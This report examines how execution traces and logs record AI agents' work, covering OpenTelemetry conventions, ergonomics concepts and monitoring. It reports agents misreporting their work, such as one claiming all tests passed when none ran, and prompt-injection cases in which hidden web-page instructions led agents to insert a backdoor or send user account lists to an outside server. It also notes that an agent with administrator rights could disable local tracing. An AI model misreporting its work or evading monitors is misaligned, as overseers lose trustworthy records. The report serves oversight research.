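# Execution traces as evidence of how AI agents' work gets done

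## Agent traces and the work they stand for

An execution trace is the ordered record of the steps a piece of software took while carrying out a task. Programmers have long used traces to find out why a program was slow or why it broke. They now also collect traces from AI agents, partly to learn how the work was done. An agent may open files, run commands and write documents for an hour with nobody watching, then return a result and perhaps a short message. The trace is often the only detailed account of what the agent did.

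The result alone can mislead. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) compared agents with human workers in a range of occupations and found that the agents finished 88.3 to 96.6% faster but produced lower-quality work, with faults that included fabrication and misuse of tools. A made-up figure in a finished spreadsheet looks like any other, and only the steps that led to it show that it was made up. Companies also want a record of the steps for oversight. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites a Deloitte survey in which 74% of companies expected to make at least moderate use of agents within two years, while 21% reported a mature way of governing them. Deloitte considers audit trails of complete action sequences essential to such governance. But after reviewing 90 studies from 2024 to August 2026, Wang and colleagues conclude that a detailed log is not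 necessarily sufficient evidence. Whether it is sufficient depends on what one wants to learn about the work. Ergonomists have studied the gap between work and its descriptions since the 1950s and have a vocabulary for describing what one wants to learn.

### The record of one run

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal in a loop. The model requests a tool call, other software runs it and adds the result to the model's input, and the model makes its next request. The software around the model is called the harness, and it supplies the tools, instructions, memory and stopping rules. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) uses "scaffold" for much the same thing. A run is one attempt at one task, from the first instruction to the final output. *Work Agents* (2026) treats the model and harness as a single system, whose outcome a person or a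 program checks against the request. The harness usually also records the run, so the model does not write the list of its own tool calls.

Most tools for recording runs borrow their format from OpenTelemetry, an open standard for telemetry, the data that running software sends out about itself. Telemetry comprises logs (messages about single events), metrics (numbers such as response times) and traces. *A²E* (2026) describes a trace under this standard as a set of spans, which are timed steps, each with a start, an end, a status and a link to the step that caused it. The topmost span covers the whole run, and the spans beneath it cover increasingly specific operations. Under OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI, as *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) explains, the start of an agent, a call to a model and a call to a tool each become a span, while the duration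 and the number of tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) become metrics. The contents of a trace matter more for an agent than for an ordinary web service. In an example from *Agent System Operations* (2026), a refund request passes through several agents, and the trace has to include what each of them received and produced for anyone to understand the outcome. A typical run in *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) has between some tens and a few hundred spans, and one run of an agent for database queries had 64.

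In a much smaller, invented run, a developer gives an agent the name of a failing test in a billing program and asks for a fix. The test fails because an invoice total comes out one cent too low. The trace contains five tool calls.

| Step | Start | Duration | Activity | Input | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:02:04 | 0.1 s | read | `invoice.py` | ok |
| 2 | 10:02:11 | 3.2 s | test | `test_total` | failed: expected 10.50, got 10.49 |
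| 3 | 10:02:31 | 0.1 s | edit | `invoice.py`, line 48 | ok, 1 line changed |
| 4 | 10:02:38 | 3.1 s | test | `test_total` | passed |
| 5 | 10:02:52 | 0.4 s | submit | patch, 1 file | ok |

At 10:41 the developer merges the patch into the main version of the program. The project's version-control system records the merge under the developer's name, but the trace does not include it because the trace ended when the agent submitted the patch. Each row of the table is a span, and all five have the same parent span, which covers the whole run. The gaps between the rows, such as the seventeen seconds before the edit, are mostly time spent on calls to the model. A fuller trace would give each call its own span, with the model's name, the token count and perhaps the input and output text.

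The word "trace" has another meaning in process mining, a branch of data analysis that reconstructs how an organisation's processes run from the records in its information systems. Process miners start from an event log, a table in which each row gives a case (such as one insurance claim), an activity and a time. A trace is the sequence of activities in one case. For the repair, it would be read, test, edit, test, submit. Thousands of runs are easy to compare in this form because many of them share the same sequence and count as a single variant. But the sequence leaves out much else, including whether each test passed. In the repair, the first test failed and the second passed, but a run in which both failed and the agent submitted the patch anyway would have the same trace. Where they can, process miners attach further data to each event, such as who carried it out. The software engineer's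 trace is a tree of timed spans, so it also records which step caused which and which steps overlapped. Writers on AI agents usually mean the tree when they use the word.

### Work-as-imagined and work-as-done

*The French-speaking ergonomists' approach to work activity* (Daniellou, 2005) explains how the idea that work differs from its description arose in France. André Ombredane, a neuropsychologist, and Jean-Marie Faverge, a statistician, worked at a centre that selected adults for continuing education, where they found that the aptitude tests did not match the demands of real jobs. In 1955 they published *L'analyse du travail*, which French-speaking ergonomists regard as the foundation of their field. Ombredane's introduction separates the What of work, meaning the requirements of the task, from the How, meaning the attitude and the sequences of operations with which the people observed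 actually meet them. Ombredane and Faverge added that workers have to find their own cues to how the requirements are changing from moment to moment, and that whoever analyses the work must identify those cues. For the agent in the table, the decisive cue is the message in the second row that the program returned 10.49 where the test expected 10.50, and a log that kept the activities but not the results would lose it.

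Later ergonomists in France distinguished *travail prescrit* (prescribed work) from *travail réalisé* (realised work). Erik Hollnagel, a Danish researcher on industrial and patient safety, uses the English terms work-as-imagined and work-as-done. *Can We Ever Imagine How Work Is Done?* (Hollnagel, 2017) defines work-as-imagined as all the assumptions, spoken or not, that people have about how work should be done, and work-as-done as how something is actually done, in one case or as a routine. People also imagine their own work, but they soon notice the mismatch because they run into the obstacles themselves. Problems arise when planners, managers or investigators make assumptions about work that others do in another place and at another time. They rely on old and partial information and get no feedback to correct them. Hollnagel adds that a description of work always presupposes a description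 of the conditions, and that outside a few tightly controlled industries, such as chip production, nobody knows the conditions well enough to prescribe every step.

*Using Functional Resonance Analysis Methodology to identify potential safety improvements* shows how much a written procedure can differ from the work as done. It examined how staff at an animal hospital give medicines by infusion. The written procedure had seven tasks, while the researchers' model of the work as done had 43 functions, some of which ran at the same time or were spread over the whole process. Part of that difference is in the level of detail, since the model also counts background functions that no procedure would list. But the procedure also misrepresents the work by listing the seven tasks in sequence when phases overlap.

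Hollnagel and Clay-Williams stress that the pair of terms lets one compare what people are expected to do with what they do, without judging either to be correct. Scientific management, an older tradition, took the plan as right and the practice as a less effective version of it. Hollnagel sees the same assumption in what he calls Safety-I, which looks for the causes of accidents and tries to bring the work back into line with the plan. Safety-II, his alternative, starts from the question of why work usually goes right and tries to make sure that it continues to do so. It therefore needs evidence about ordinary success, which is scarce. Hollnagel writes that an explanation of how the work was done is often mandatory when something has gone wrong, but that the need for one is practically non-existent when things have worked as they should. He overstates this a little, since some airlines put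 observers in cockpits on uneventful flights, but the description fits most work.

Successful runs are worth studying partly because a habit found in every failed run may be just as common in the runs that succeeded. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) analysed 5,851 sessions in which developers had used coding agents on their own projects. In the 2,646 sessions that contained both a recognisable plan and a log of tool calls, the agents left out an average of 27.7% of the steps they had announced. An investigator who read only the sessions that ended badly would have seen these omissions repeatedly and might well have blamed them. But how far a session strayed from its plan was not associated with whether the developer later changed or removed the agent's lines (odds ratio 1.00, 95% interval 0.74 to 1.35). Later changes to the code are a rough sign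 of trouble, and the study relied on a language model to pick the plans out of the agents' prose (about four in five of the units it extracted were really there). Even so, departures from the plan look like a normal feature of this work, which nobody could have learned from the failed sessions alone.

Besides work-as-imagined and work-as-done, the psychologist Steven Shorrock names two other basic varieties of work, work-as-prescribed and work-as-disclosed, in a passage reproduced in Hodges' Model's *Fallacies of Work as Imagined* (2019). The four overlap only in part. Work-as-prescribed is work as set out in rules, procedures and guidelines. Work-as-disclosed is what people say or write about work, casually or formally. Shorrock writes that it departs from work-as-done because the speaker may not know the work, may find its technical details hard to explain, or may fear the consequences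 of candour. *I know I shouldn't but …*, a study of nurses' workarounds, describes a nurse who in a private interview denied ever using workarounds, but in a group discussion with senior staff agreed that they were normal. The researchers had seen the nurse use them.

### Work-as-logged

A trace fits none of these four varieties well. This report calls it work-as-logged, meaning the picture of the work that electronic records give. It merits a separate category because of how that picture is produced.

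Someone first has to decide which events to record. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), an early argument for keeping activity logs, defines them as records of "certain inputs and outputs" of an agent. The code that makes the selection is called instrumentation. In the observability layer described in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026), the span for a model call names the provider and the model, but includes the prompt, if at all, only as a short preview and a digital fingerprint. Fingerprints can show whether two prompts were identical, but the prompts can't be read from them. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found the model's reasoning text in only 670 of their 5,851 sessions, and the median length of those passages was 40 characters, so they were probably summaries. When they looked for a second dataset outside programming,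 one candidate stored each step as a type of action with screen coordinates and none of the agent's prose. Some kinds of question may therefore be impossible to answer from a trace. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) points out that the span for an API call need not identify the human objective behind the call, the other providers that were available or the authority under which the agent acted.

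The selected actions must then be sorted into categories. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich sorted every tool call into six types, including EXECUTE, which covers running commands, tests and builds. In one session, the agent claimed in its closing message that all tests passed. The log did contain EXECUTE actions, but each was a text search through the test files, and no test ever ran. Someone who saw only the categories could have mistaken these searches for test runs, and had to read the commands to tell the difference. Hospital data can also lack the detail an analysis needs. Martin et al. (2024), in *Process mining using EHR data*, list records that give a date where the analysis needs a time of day, or a department where it needs a person.

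The third feature of work-as-logged is that it can exist without anyone having believed or said it. Work-as-imagined is someone's opinion, work-as-prescribed is a set of rules someone wrote, and work-as-disclosed is what someone said. A row in the table above exists because a programmer wrote code that adds a row whenever a tool call ends, and that programmer may never have heard of the billing program. Shorrock's reasons for gaps in disclosure (ignorance, awkwardness and fear) therefore do not explain gaps in a log. The remedies also differ, since a manager who wants franker accounts has to make it safe to be frank, while a fuller log requires a change to the code.

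People can still manipulate what a log records. Some nurses in the workaround study gave medicines early but waited until the scheduled time to sign for them in the electronic system. The system correctly recorded when they signed, but a reader would be wrong to take that as the time the patient received the drug.

In the test repair, work-as-logged may differ from each of the other descriptions. The developer's manager supposes that the agent studies the whole billing module before changing anything, but the trace shows only one read of one file. The project's written rules require a new test with every change to billing code, and no step in the trace adds one. The agent's closing message was "Fixed the rounding error, all tests pass", but the trace contains only one test, run twice. The difference from work-as-done is harder to notice because nothing in the table looks odd. Suppose the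 harness cuts off long files after 200 lines, so the model worked from only part of `invoice.py`. The first row would still be "read, ok".

An agent's closing message is the closest thing it produces to work-as-disclosed, but it mentions few of the agent's actions. In the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich examined, the message referred on average to 9.4% of the actions in the log. Some omission is unavoidable, since the median session had 59 actions and the median message made four claims. The messages also leaned towards the plan. The further a session strayed from its announced steps, the more the sequence implied by its message resembled those steps instead of the ones in the log (a rank correlation of 0.55 over 2,327 sessions). All the sessions come from programming, and 82.9% of them from Claude Code, so the figures may not carry over to other work. The study checks both plan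 and message against the log, which is a sound way to establish whether an agent made a certain call. The log is less reliable for establishing whether something happened, because many projects run their tests automatically on every commit, and those tests would leave no tool call.

A trace often stores the model's reasoning and closing message as text inside its spans, so it contains disclosure as well as logging. A span's start time and the sentence "all tests pass" may appear a line apart in the same file, but they are very different kinds of evidence, because the first is logged and the second is the model's own claim.

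Others have used terms close to work-as-logged. Shorrock (2020), in *Proxies for work-as-done*, argues that nearly every attempt to understand or change work deals with a proxy for the activity, and a log is one such proxy. Shorrock (2021), in *Whose work is it anyway?*, extends the list of proxies to include work-as-measured, work-as-analysed, work-as-observed and several more, and the same names appear in Shorrock (2024), *Work-as-Done, Proxies & Archetypes*. *Types of Work, an Explainer* adds work-as-reported. *From bedside to bytes*, on health care, observes that documentation determines what counts as legitimate work and that undocumented care is invisible to the organisation. None of these lists includes work-as-logged. It overlaps with work-as-measured, but a measure is a number that somebody has chosen to compute, such as the average time per repair, while an event log is the material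 from which people compute many such numbers, including some that nobody had in mind when the logging began. Anything missing from the log is also missing from every measure based on it.

### When a record may replace observation

If a trace is a proxy for an agent's work, its value depends on what it is used for. Anyone using a trace therefore needs to know when, and for which kinds of questions about the work, it can replace observation.

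For some authors, the record is clearly better than any observer. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) describes TRACE, a system for auditing agents that stores the complete text the harness assembles before each model call, every tool call, and every change to the agent's memory and workspace files. A researcher can read exactly what the model had in front of it when it produced a given request, which nobody could establish for a human worker. The logging is also hidden from the agent. Other authors want records to supplement direct study. Mannhardt and Toussaint, in *Revealing Work Practices in Hospitals Using Process Mining*, present event log analysis as a complement to interviews and observation. *When Does AI Augment Work?* (2026) proposes adding employee surveys and interviews to the records of work that people and agents share, partly because formal adoption data may miss unofficial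 use of AI.

Observing work directly takes many people, which is why records are so tempting. Berdahl, Moran and colleagues (2019), in *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior*, compared what emergency physicians had entered in patients' records with what they had done. Twelve observers covered nine physicians in training over 180 patient encounters. The observations corroborated 38.5% of the groups of symptoms that the physicians had documented asking about and 53.2% of the body systems that they had documented examining. The records alone could not have provided these figures. Nine physicians are too few to generalise far, and Berdahl and colleagues say that more research is needed. The figures also concern notes that people wrote about their own work, so they bear more on an agent's closing message than on its list of tool calls.

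Observation covers few cases, and people may also work differently when they know that someone is watching. In the test repair, a question about the agent's second test can be answered from the table, without an observer. The table doesn't show how people prepared for the run or what the developer did between 10:02 and 10:41, when they may have read the patch, tried an invoice by hand or had lunch. To find out, somebody would have to ask the developer or sit beside them, and a developer who is being watched may well read the patch more carefully than usual.

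## What instrumentation records of an agent's run

Each row in the test repair table passed through several pieces of software before anyone could read it, and any of them can drop some of an event's detail. The fourth row, which records the test that passed at 10:02:38, took the usual path through this software.

### From an event to a stored record

A row in a trace begins with a hook, a place in the harness where programmers can attach code that runs when a given event occurs, such as the start or end of a tool call. Many developers build agents from ready-made frameworks, so someone has to fit hooks to each framework. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes this work as finding suitable extension points, mapping the framework's operations to standard names, testing the result and maintaining it as the framework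 changes. This takes so much engineering time that OpenTelemetry has been testing whether a team of agents can do much of it, with engineers reviewing the plan and the code.

An event without a hook leaves no record. This is likely to happen with tool calls, because an application's own code often runs tools directly. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* calls for developers to instrument by hand any tool calls that the automatic code misses. If the repair agent's developer had written "submit" as an ordinary function outside the tool mechanism, the table would have four rows and would still look complete. The agents in OpenTelemetry's trial use a program named Weaver to check the telemetry their code sends, but such a check can find faults only in telemetry that was sent.

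When the hook fires, the instrumentation opens a span. Some systems decide at this moment whether to keep the trace. The standard OpenTelemetry software exports a span only after it has ended, so if the harness crashes in the middle of a command, the trace may be missing the span for the command that caused the crash. A lost parent link does less damage because the span survives, though it appears to belong to a different run.

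The instrumentation then attaches attributes, which are labelled values such as the tool's name. The conventions treat a tool's arguments and result as optional, and instrumentation that follows them records neither unless someone turns them on. With the default settings, the two test runs in the repair would look almost identical, with the same tool name and durations of 3.2 and 3.1 seconds. The message that the program returned 10.49 would be missing. Turning results on may not capture it, because the conventions define the result attribute as what the tool returned if the execution succeeded, and whether a failing test counts as a success depends on the test tool. If the tool reports a failing test as an error, the span gets an error class and perhaps a short message, and the output the agent used to work out its repair may be lost.

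Any content that is attached may be shortened or altered. Messages can exceed the limits that storage systems set for a single value, and they often contain personal data, so instrumentation may offer to cut long messages or pass them through a function, supplied by the application's developers, that can alter the text. If the program also records the messages on the span, OpenTelemetry recommends recording the altered version, so a reader of the span can't tell what the model received unless the function marks where it removed something. Companies can also redact later, in a collector, a separate program that gathers telemetry from many sources. The collector in Honeycomb's *OpenTelemetry Collector Configuration for LLM Observability* (2026) converts differing attribute names to one scheme, redacts sensitive content and exports the rest. Redaction rules are usually crude. A rule that deletes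 long numbers to protect card details would also delete invoice numbers, which somebody investigating the billing repair might need.

Records can also be lost during export and storage. Programs normally send spans in batches from a queue of fixed size, and the standard software drops spans when the queue is full. Recording full prompts makes this more likely, and OpenTelemetry recommends adjusting the batch settings for them. Stored records also expire. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (Dey and Viradecha, 2026) reports an early 2026 audit of Agentverse, a platform that hosts agents. Users could fetch only the latest log entries and could not search the logs, and the platform kept no history beyond a rolling window. An investigator who looked a month after a run would have found no logs of it, though the platform was changing quickly and these limits may no longer apply.

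### The OpenTelemetry conventions for generative AI

OpenTelemetry's semantic conventions standardize the names of operations and attributes so that traces from different products can be compared. The spring 2026 text lists eight operations: three ways of asking a model for output (`chat`, `generate_content` and `text_completion`), `embeddings` (turning text into numbers for search), `retrieval` (fetching documents), `execute_tool`, `create_agent` and `invoke_agent`.

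| Group | Main attributes | When instrumentation records them |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | operation name, provider name | always for model and agent spans; tool spans need only the operation name |
| Model | model requested, model that responded | when available |
| Identity | agent name, agent version, conversation identifier | when available |
| Settings | temperature, seed, maximum output tokens | recommended |
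| Usage and ending | input and output tokens, reason the model stopped, error class | recommended; the error class is compulsory after an error |
| Content | system instructions, input and output messages, tool definitions, tool arguments and results | only if someone opts in |

The last row matters most for anyone who wants to learn how the work got done. An earlier version, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, allowed instrumentation to capture prompts and outputs but required a way to turn this off, partly for privacy. In the current version, capture is off by default, and the reasons given also include size, storage cost and regulation. It suggests recording content on the spans if the volume is manageable and the storage complies with privacy rules, for example while developers are still testing a product. For production, it recommends keeping the content in a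 separate store with its own access controls and putting a reference on the span. The conventions don't yet define a common format for those references, only a "TODO", so each company has to devise its own.

Not all products follow the recommended default. Cloudflare's *Tracing* covers two agent frameworks that instrument agents automatically and send data to the same dashboard. Think stores no messages or tool payloads unless the developer asks for them, while Flue stores messages, instructions, arguments and results unless the developer turns this off. Two teams on one platform may therefore have very different evidence about their agents, even if neither chose what to store.

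The conventions are also still changing. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists revisions to the generative AI part in every release from 1.37 to 1.41. They include names for calls over the Model Context Protocol (MCP, an open standard that connects agents to tools), a span for retrieval, a count of reasoning tokens and an operation for whole workflows. Version 1.37 renamed the provider attribute from `gen_ai.system` to `gen_ai.provider.name`. OpenTelemetry told the makers of existing instrumentation to keep sending the old names unless a user opts in to the new ones. This prevents sudden breakage, but both sets of names remain in use. A search for the new name misses all spans from programs that still use the old one, and gives no error message. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved the conventions to their own repository in June 2026, and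 that on 21 August they still had the status "Development" and no official release.

### Application traces and system traces

All the records described so far come from hooks in the harness or framework, inside the application. They can contain the prompts, the model's replies and the tool calls it requested, but they usually stop when a tool launches another program. In the repair, the span for the test contains the command and any text it returned. The test program may also have read a settings file, written to a cache or contacted a database, but the application trace includes none of this unless the program printed it.

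System-level tracing collects data from the operating system's kernel, which starts every process and opens every file on a program's behalf. It therefore covers programs that nobody instrumented, but it doesn't record why they ran. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that sets out to tidy up some code, reads a web page containing hidden malicious instructions, and inserts a backdoor. The application trace shows a successful "execute script" call and the system trace shows a shell process writing to a file, neither of which would look unusual alone.

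AgentSight records the agent's exchanges with its model and the agent's system activity without changing the agent's code. It uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, pre-checked programs inside the kernel. One program attaches to the encryption library functions that handle the agent's traffic with the model and reads the prompts and replies unencrypted. Another records when processes start, open files and connect to the network. A filter in the kernel keeps only events from the agent and the processes descended from it.

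Zheng and colleagues then use three clues to join the two streams. They link an event to the agent through its process ancestry, and to a particular model reply if it follows that reply within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds. The link to the reply is stronger if a file name, address or command in the reply also appears in the event. Finally, a second language model, acting as a security analyst, reads the joined trace and returns an explanation with a confidence score.

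Their claim that these clues definitively establish what caused what is too strong. If a script starts its real work ten seconds later, that work falls outside the time window, and a file name that the script computes never appears in the model's reply. Ancestry would still tie such events to the agent, but not to the reply that led to them. The time window also can't separate commands that a model requests at once.

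Zheng and colleagues tried AgentSight on three cases. In the first, a project's README file led an agent to a page with a hidden prompt, and the agent sent the machine's list of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight merged 521 raw events into 37, and the second model gave the trace a high attack score because the actions did not fit the stated goal. In the second case, a research agent kept repeating the same faulty web search, which an ordinary application trace would also have shown. In the third, six coding agents working as a team delayed one another by locking files, and 3,153 events remained after merging. Such delays are hard to find from inside any one agent, so this case supports the method better than the looping search does. But Zheng and colleagues chose cases that contained problems, and they report no false alarm rate for ordinary runs.

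They also measured how much AgentSight slowed the agent, running three programming tasks three times each with and without it.

| Task | Without AgentSight | With AgentSight | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting to know a code repository | 127.98 s | 132.33 s | 3.4% |
| Writing code | 22.54 s | 23.64 s | 4.9% |
| Compiling a repository | 92.40 s | 92.72 s | 0.4% |

The average overhead is 2.9%, given in the abstract as less than 3%. A model's response time can easily vary by a second between calls, so three runs are too few to tell an overhead of 0.4% from one of 4.9%. They do suggest that overhead is not a major obstacle.

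Records can also come from a gateway between the agent and the services it uses. Snowflake's *Full-Stack Agent Tracing with Cortex AI Gateway* describes a server through which a company routes its model calls and MCP tool calls. The gateway logs each call, the identity behind it, and whether it was completed, failed or was denied by policy, even for scripts that nobody has instrumented. It doesn't record commands that an agent runs on its own machine or calls sent by another route.

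### How much of what the agent saw can be stored

The best argument for relying on traces is that they can record everything the model had to go on, apart from its training. A language model retains nothing from one call to the next, so anything it takes into account about the task must be in the text and images it receives in that call. By contrast, a physician works from a patient's face, a nurse's remark in the corridor and years of memory, and an observer can write down only part of that.

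Storing the input for a single run also takes fairly little space. With 200 model calls of 100,000 tokens each, and about four characters to a token, a run produces about 80 megabytes of text, most of it repetition because each call usually resends the conversation so far. A company can keep this record for both successful and failed runs, which no team of observers could do. The harness writes the record as the work happens, so nobody has to reconstruct events from memory.

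A trace may lack part of the model's input when a company rents its model from a provider, as most do. The company's spans contain only what it sent. The provider can add instructions on its servers, and no attribute on the client's side would show them. The number of input tokens gives a weak clue. Under OpenTelemetry's conventions, instrumentation should report the provider's own total where there is one, so a count far above the length of the stored messages and tool definitions would suggest extra text, unless the provider leaves its additions out of the count. Some providers also store the conversation history, so the client sends only the newest message. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* distinguishes agents that run inside the caller's own process from remote ones, for which the caller may have only a single span around the entire job.

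Traces can also lack the model's reasoning. Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, but providers often return only a summary of it or nothing. A trace with the new token count might show that a model used 4,000 tokens on reasoning before it edited line 48, but include none of the text. This is a smaller objection than the hidden prompts, because nobody can record a person's thoughts either.

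A model can also change while its name stays the same. The conventions have one field for the model that the client requested and another for the model that responded, such as `gpt-4` and `gpt-4-0613` in OpenTelemetry's examples. The second field shows a switch between named versions, but not a change that the provider makes to the model or its serving software without renaming it. If the client uses a reseller, even the provider's name may be wrong, since OpenTelemetry defines it as the instrumentation's best knowledge. A change without a new name is also hard to detect by comparing runs, because identical inputs produce a range of behaviours, as Steinder and Franke (2026) stress in *Towards an Agent Operating System*. If the repair agent starts to skip its second test in June, a handful of runs can't show whether the model changed or the agent's behaviour merely varied.

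Finally, agents read things that later change. Under the conventions, a trace should record at least an identifier and a relevance score for each retrieved document, so a trace that records only these may point to a page that somebody has since rewritten. Saving the model's full input preserves the text that reached the model, but not what the agent could have read and didn't. In the repair, if the harness cut off `invoice.py` after 200 lines, the stored input has only those 200 lines. Someone can recover the rest from version control if they know which version the agent was working on. A web page or a live database often has no such history, and then nobody can establish whether the agent overlooked something.

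The claim that agents are easier to record than people holds best for a company that runs its own model and stores every input and tool result. If a company calls a remote agent service with default settings, the trace may contain less than a colleague could learn by watching a person work.

### Records by the harness and statements by the model

Even a full trace mixes the harness's records with the model's own claims. Steinder and Franke of IBM argue that the platform must keep the record because capable agents under pressure may fabricate success or suppress evidence of failure. They rely on earlier research and ran no experiment, but the platform would still need to keep the record if an agent were merely careless.

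The harness's records show whether the agent made a call, provided that every tool has a hook. They can't confirm that the agent fixed a rounding error, since that depends on the program and not on the calls. The model's statements are poor evidence against these records, but they can point to a gap in them. If an agent correctly quotes a line from a file that no recorded step opened, a hook is probably missing.

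The arguments in a tool call need careful reading because the model writes them and the harness carries them out. A test command recorded as an argument is the command the tool received. But if the tool also takes a short description and the model writes "run the full test suite", that text is only the model's claim about the command.

A system-level trace can serve as a check on the harness. The harness's log may show that a script finished without error, while the kernel's events show that the script also contacted an unknown server. Zheng and colleagues describe the kernel boundary as tamper-proof, but their collecting program runs on the same machine as the agent, and an agent with administrator rights could presumably stop it. A harness that writes its log to a local file has the same weakness. A gateway on another server is harder for the agent to reach.

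None of these layers shows whether the work was good. Liu (2026), in the company preprint *ADE-PRF*, points out that one monitoring tool may report a successful call and another a 256-token response, but neither shows whether the agent's behaviour is still reliable. Version 1.38 of the conventions added an event for evaluations, so a trace can now include a quality score, but a person or program still has to judge the work and supply the score.

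| Question | Application trace, with content recording on | System-level trace |
|---|---|---|
| What did the agent call? | Every tool call that has a hook, with its arguments | Every program that the agent or its child processes started on that machine, including programs inside a script |
| What did the agent see? | The model's input as the client sent it, minus redactions and anything the provider added | Which files and connections the programs opened; the text that reached the model only if the tracer also intercepts model traffic, as AgentSight does |
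| What changed in the world? | What the tools returned about it | Processes started and files opened for writing; for remote systems, only that a connection took place |
| Did it help? | A test result or evaluation score, if someone arranged for one | No answer |

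## Monitoring, observability and the attention given to failure

A company that runs its repair agent thousands of times a month will not read most of the traces. Its engineers watch totals and graphs, which they call monitoring, and open individual traces when prompted, usually by a failure. Sometimes they want to know something the graphs don't show, such as how the agent makes a successful repair. Whether they can find out depends on the system's observability and on whether the company kept the traces of successful runs.

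### Chosen numbers and new questions

To monitor the repair agent, the engineers first choose measures, which might include the share of runs that end in an error, the median duration and the cost per run. They set a threshold for each measure, and software sends an alert when a measure crosses it. If the error threshold is 5% and 3% of runs end in an error, the error alert doesn't fire.

These measures cover successful runs, because the harness counts every run whether or not anyone keeps its trace, but they show little about how the agent succeeded. Suppose that after a change of model the agent stops rerunning the test before it submits. Its runs become shorter and cheaper, and the recorded error rate may fall, because a skipped test can't fail. No graph gets worse. An alert for unusually short runs would catch the change, but people mostly set alerts for measures that get worse.

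Liu describes agents whose external metrics stayed normal while the quality of their output declined. Liu proposes more monitoring, using a framework that combines 20 signals into one score out of 100. The evidence for the framework is thin, since it detected only two episodes of decline in a 15-day trial covering six agent profiles.

The word "observability" comes from control theory. Around 1960 the engineer Rudolf Kalman asked when one can work out the whole internal state of a system from its outputs. Suppose the state *x* consists of *n* quantities and changes by the rule *x*(t+1) = *Ax*(t), while sensors report *y*(t) = *Cx*(t). One can recover the state if and only if the rows of *C*, *CA*, *CA*² and so on up to *CA*ⁿ⁻¹ together have rank *n*, meaning that *n* of them are independent. A train moving at constant speed has two such quantities, position and speed, and each second its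 position increases by its speed. If the sensor reports position, *C* is (1, 0) and *CA* is (1, 1), so the rank is two and one can calculate the speed from two readings. If the sensor reports only speed, both rows are (0, 1), so the rank is one and one cannot work out the position from any number of readings.

Software engineers adopted the term "observability" in the 2010s, and Charity Majors, a co-founder of Honeycomb, did much to popularise it. For Majors, a system is observable if engineers can understand any state it gets into, even one they have never seen, by querying it from outside and without adding new code. A monitoring system adds up events as they arrive and keeps the totals, so engineers must request a breakdown by customer or tool in advance. Each extra label multiplies the number of totals, and 200 repositories, 50 tools and 20 versions of an agent give 200,000 combinations.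 Observability in this sense requires storing one event for each operation, with dozens or hundreds of fields, and computing totals only when somebody asks for them.

With such events, the engineers could ask in October how many of September's successful repairs included a test after the last edit, even if nobody had thought of the question in September. Safety-II depends on questions of this kind. But the engineers can only answer them using fields that someone had already chosen to record. If no field shows whether the harness cut a file short, they can't find out how often successful repairs were based on only part of a file.

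The distinction between monitoring and observability is partly marketing. Honeycomb sells storage for detailed events, so Majors's definition fits its product well, and makers of older monitoring tools have since started calling theirs observability tools too. Liu lists Prometheus, a program that collects metrics and triggers alerts, among observability tools. Software engineers also dropped the part of Kalman's idea that made it exact, a rank computed from a system's equations, because nobody has those equations for a language model's run. Still, it matters whether a company stores individual runs or only totals, because nobody can recover the runs from the totals.

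### Where developers put log statements

Most programs that an agent calls keep records in an older way, through log statements, lines of code that write a message when they run. Each statement has a level, such as error, info or debug. Whoever runs the program chooses a level, and the program writes only messages at that level or a more serious one. *An Empirical Study on Logging Evolution On Stack Overflow* (2026) describes the levels as a way for developers to trade detail against the overhead of producing it.

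Yuan, Park and Zhou (2012), in *Characterizing Logging Practices in Open-Source Software*, examined four widely used server programs and found that about one in every 30 lines of code was logging code. Developers had revised 36% of the messages at least once solely to improve the logging. A log is partly a record of past problems because, according to the paper, developers write many messages only after a failure has shown they were needed.

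Default settings skew logs further toward failure. *Be Conservative*, by Yuan, Park and colleagues, examined five programs and found that 97% of the log statements active by default recorded errors or warnings, because developers usually switch off routine bookkeeping messages to save running time. Even so, of 250 failures that users had reported, 142 (57%) left no related log message. In 85 of those 142 there had been an obvious place to log something, and in 46 of them the program had already detected the error but not recorded it. All five programs are open-source and written in C or C++, so the percentages may differ elsewhere.

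Industrial code also logs normal operation. Fu, Lin and colleagues (2014), in *Where Do Developers Log?*, studied two Microsoft systems of 2.5 and 10.4 million lines and sorted the logged code into five kinds. *Log-based software monitoring* (2019) groups three of these as responses to unexpected situations: a failed assertion, an exception, and a function that returns an unexpected value. The other two serve regular monitoring, and record which branch of the logic the program took or that it reached a point of interest. These two are the useful ones for reconstructing ordinary work, but they need more judgement from the developer because normal steps, unlike exceptions, are not already marked in the code.

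Many normal steps get no log statement. *An Exploratory Study of Log Placement Recommendation in an Enterprise System* (2021) found log statements in only 7.7% of the 309,527 methods (named blocks of code) in one company's Java software. They appeared most often in if-else branches, followed by the clauses that handle exceptions. An if-else branch may deal with an error or with a normal choice, so the count can't show how much of this logging concerned failure. Developers also seem to have no agreed method for deciding what to log. *The Sense of Logging in the Linux Kernel* (2022) cites a survey of 66 developers that found no systematic way of weighing the benefits of logging against its drawbacks.

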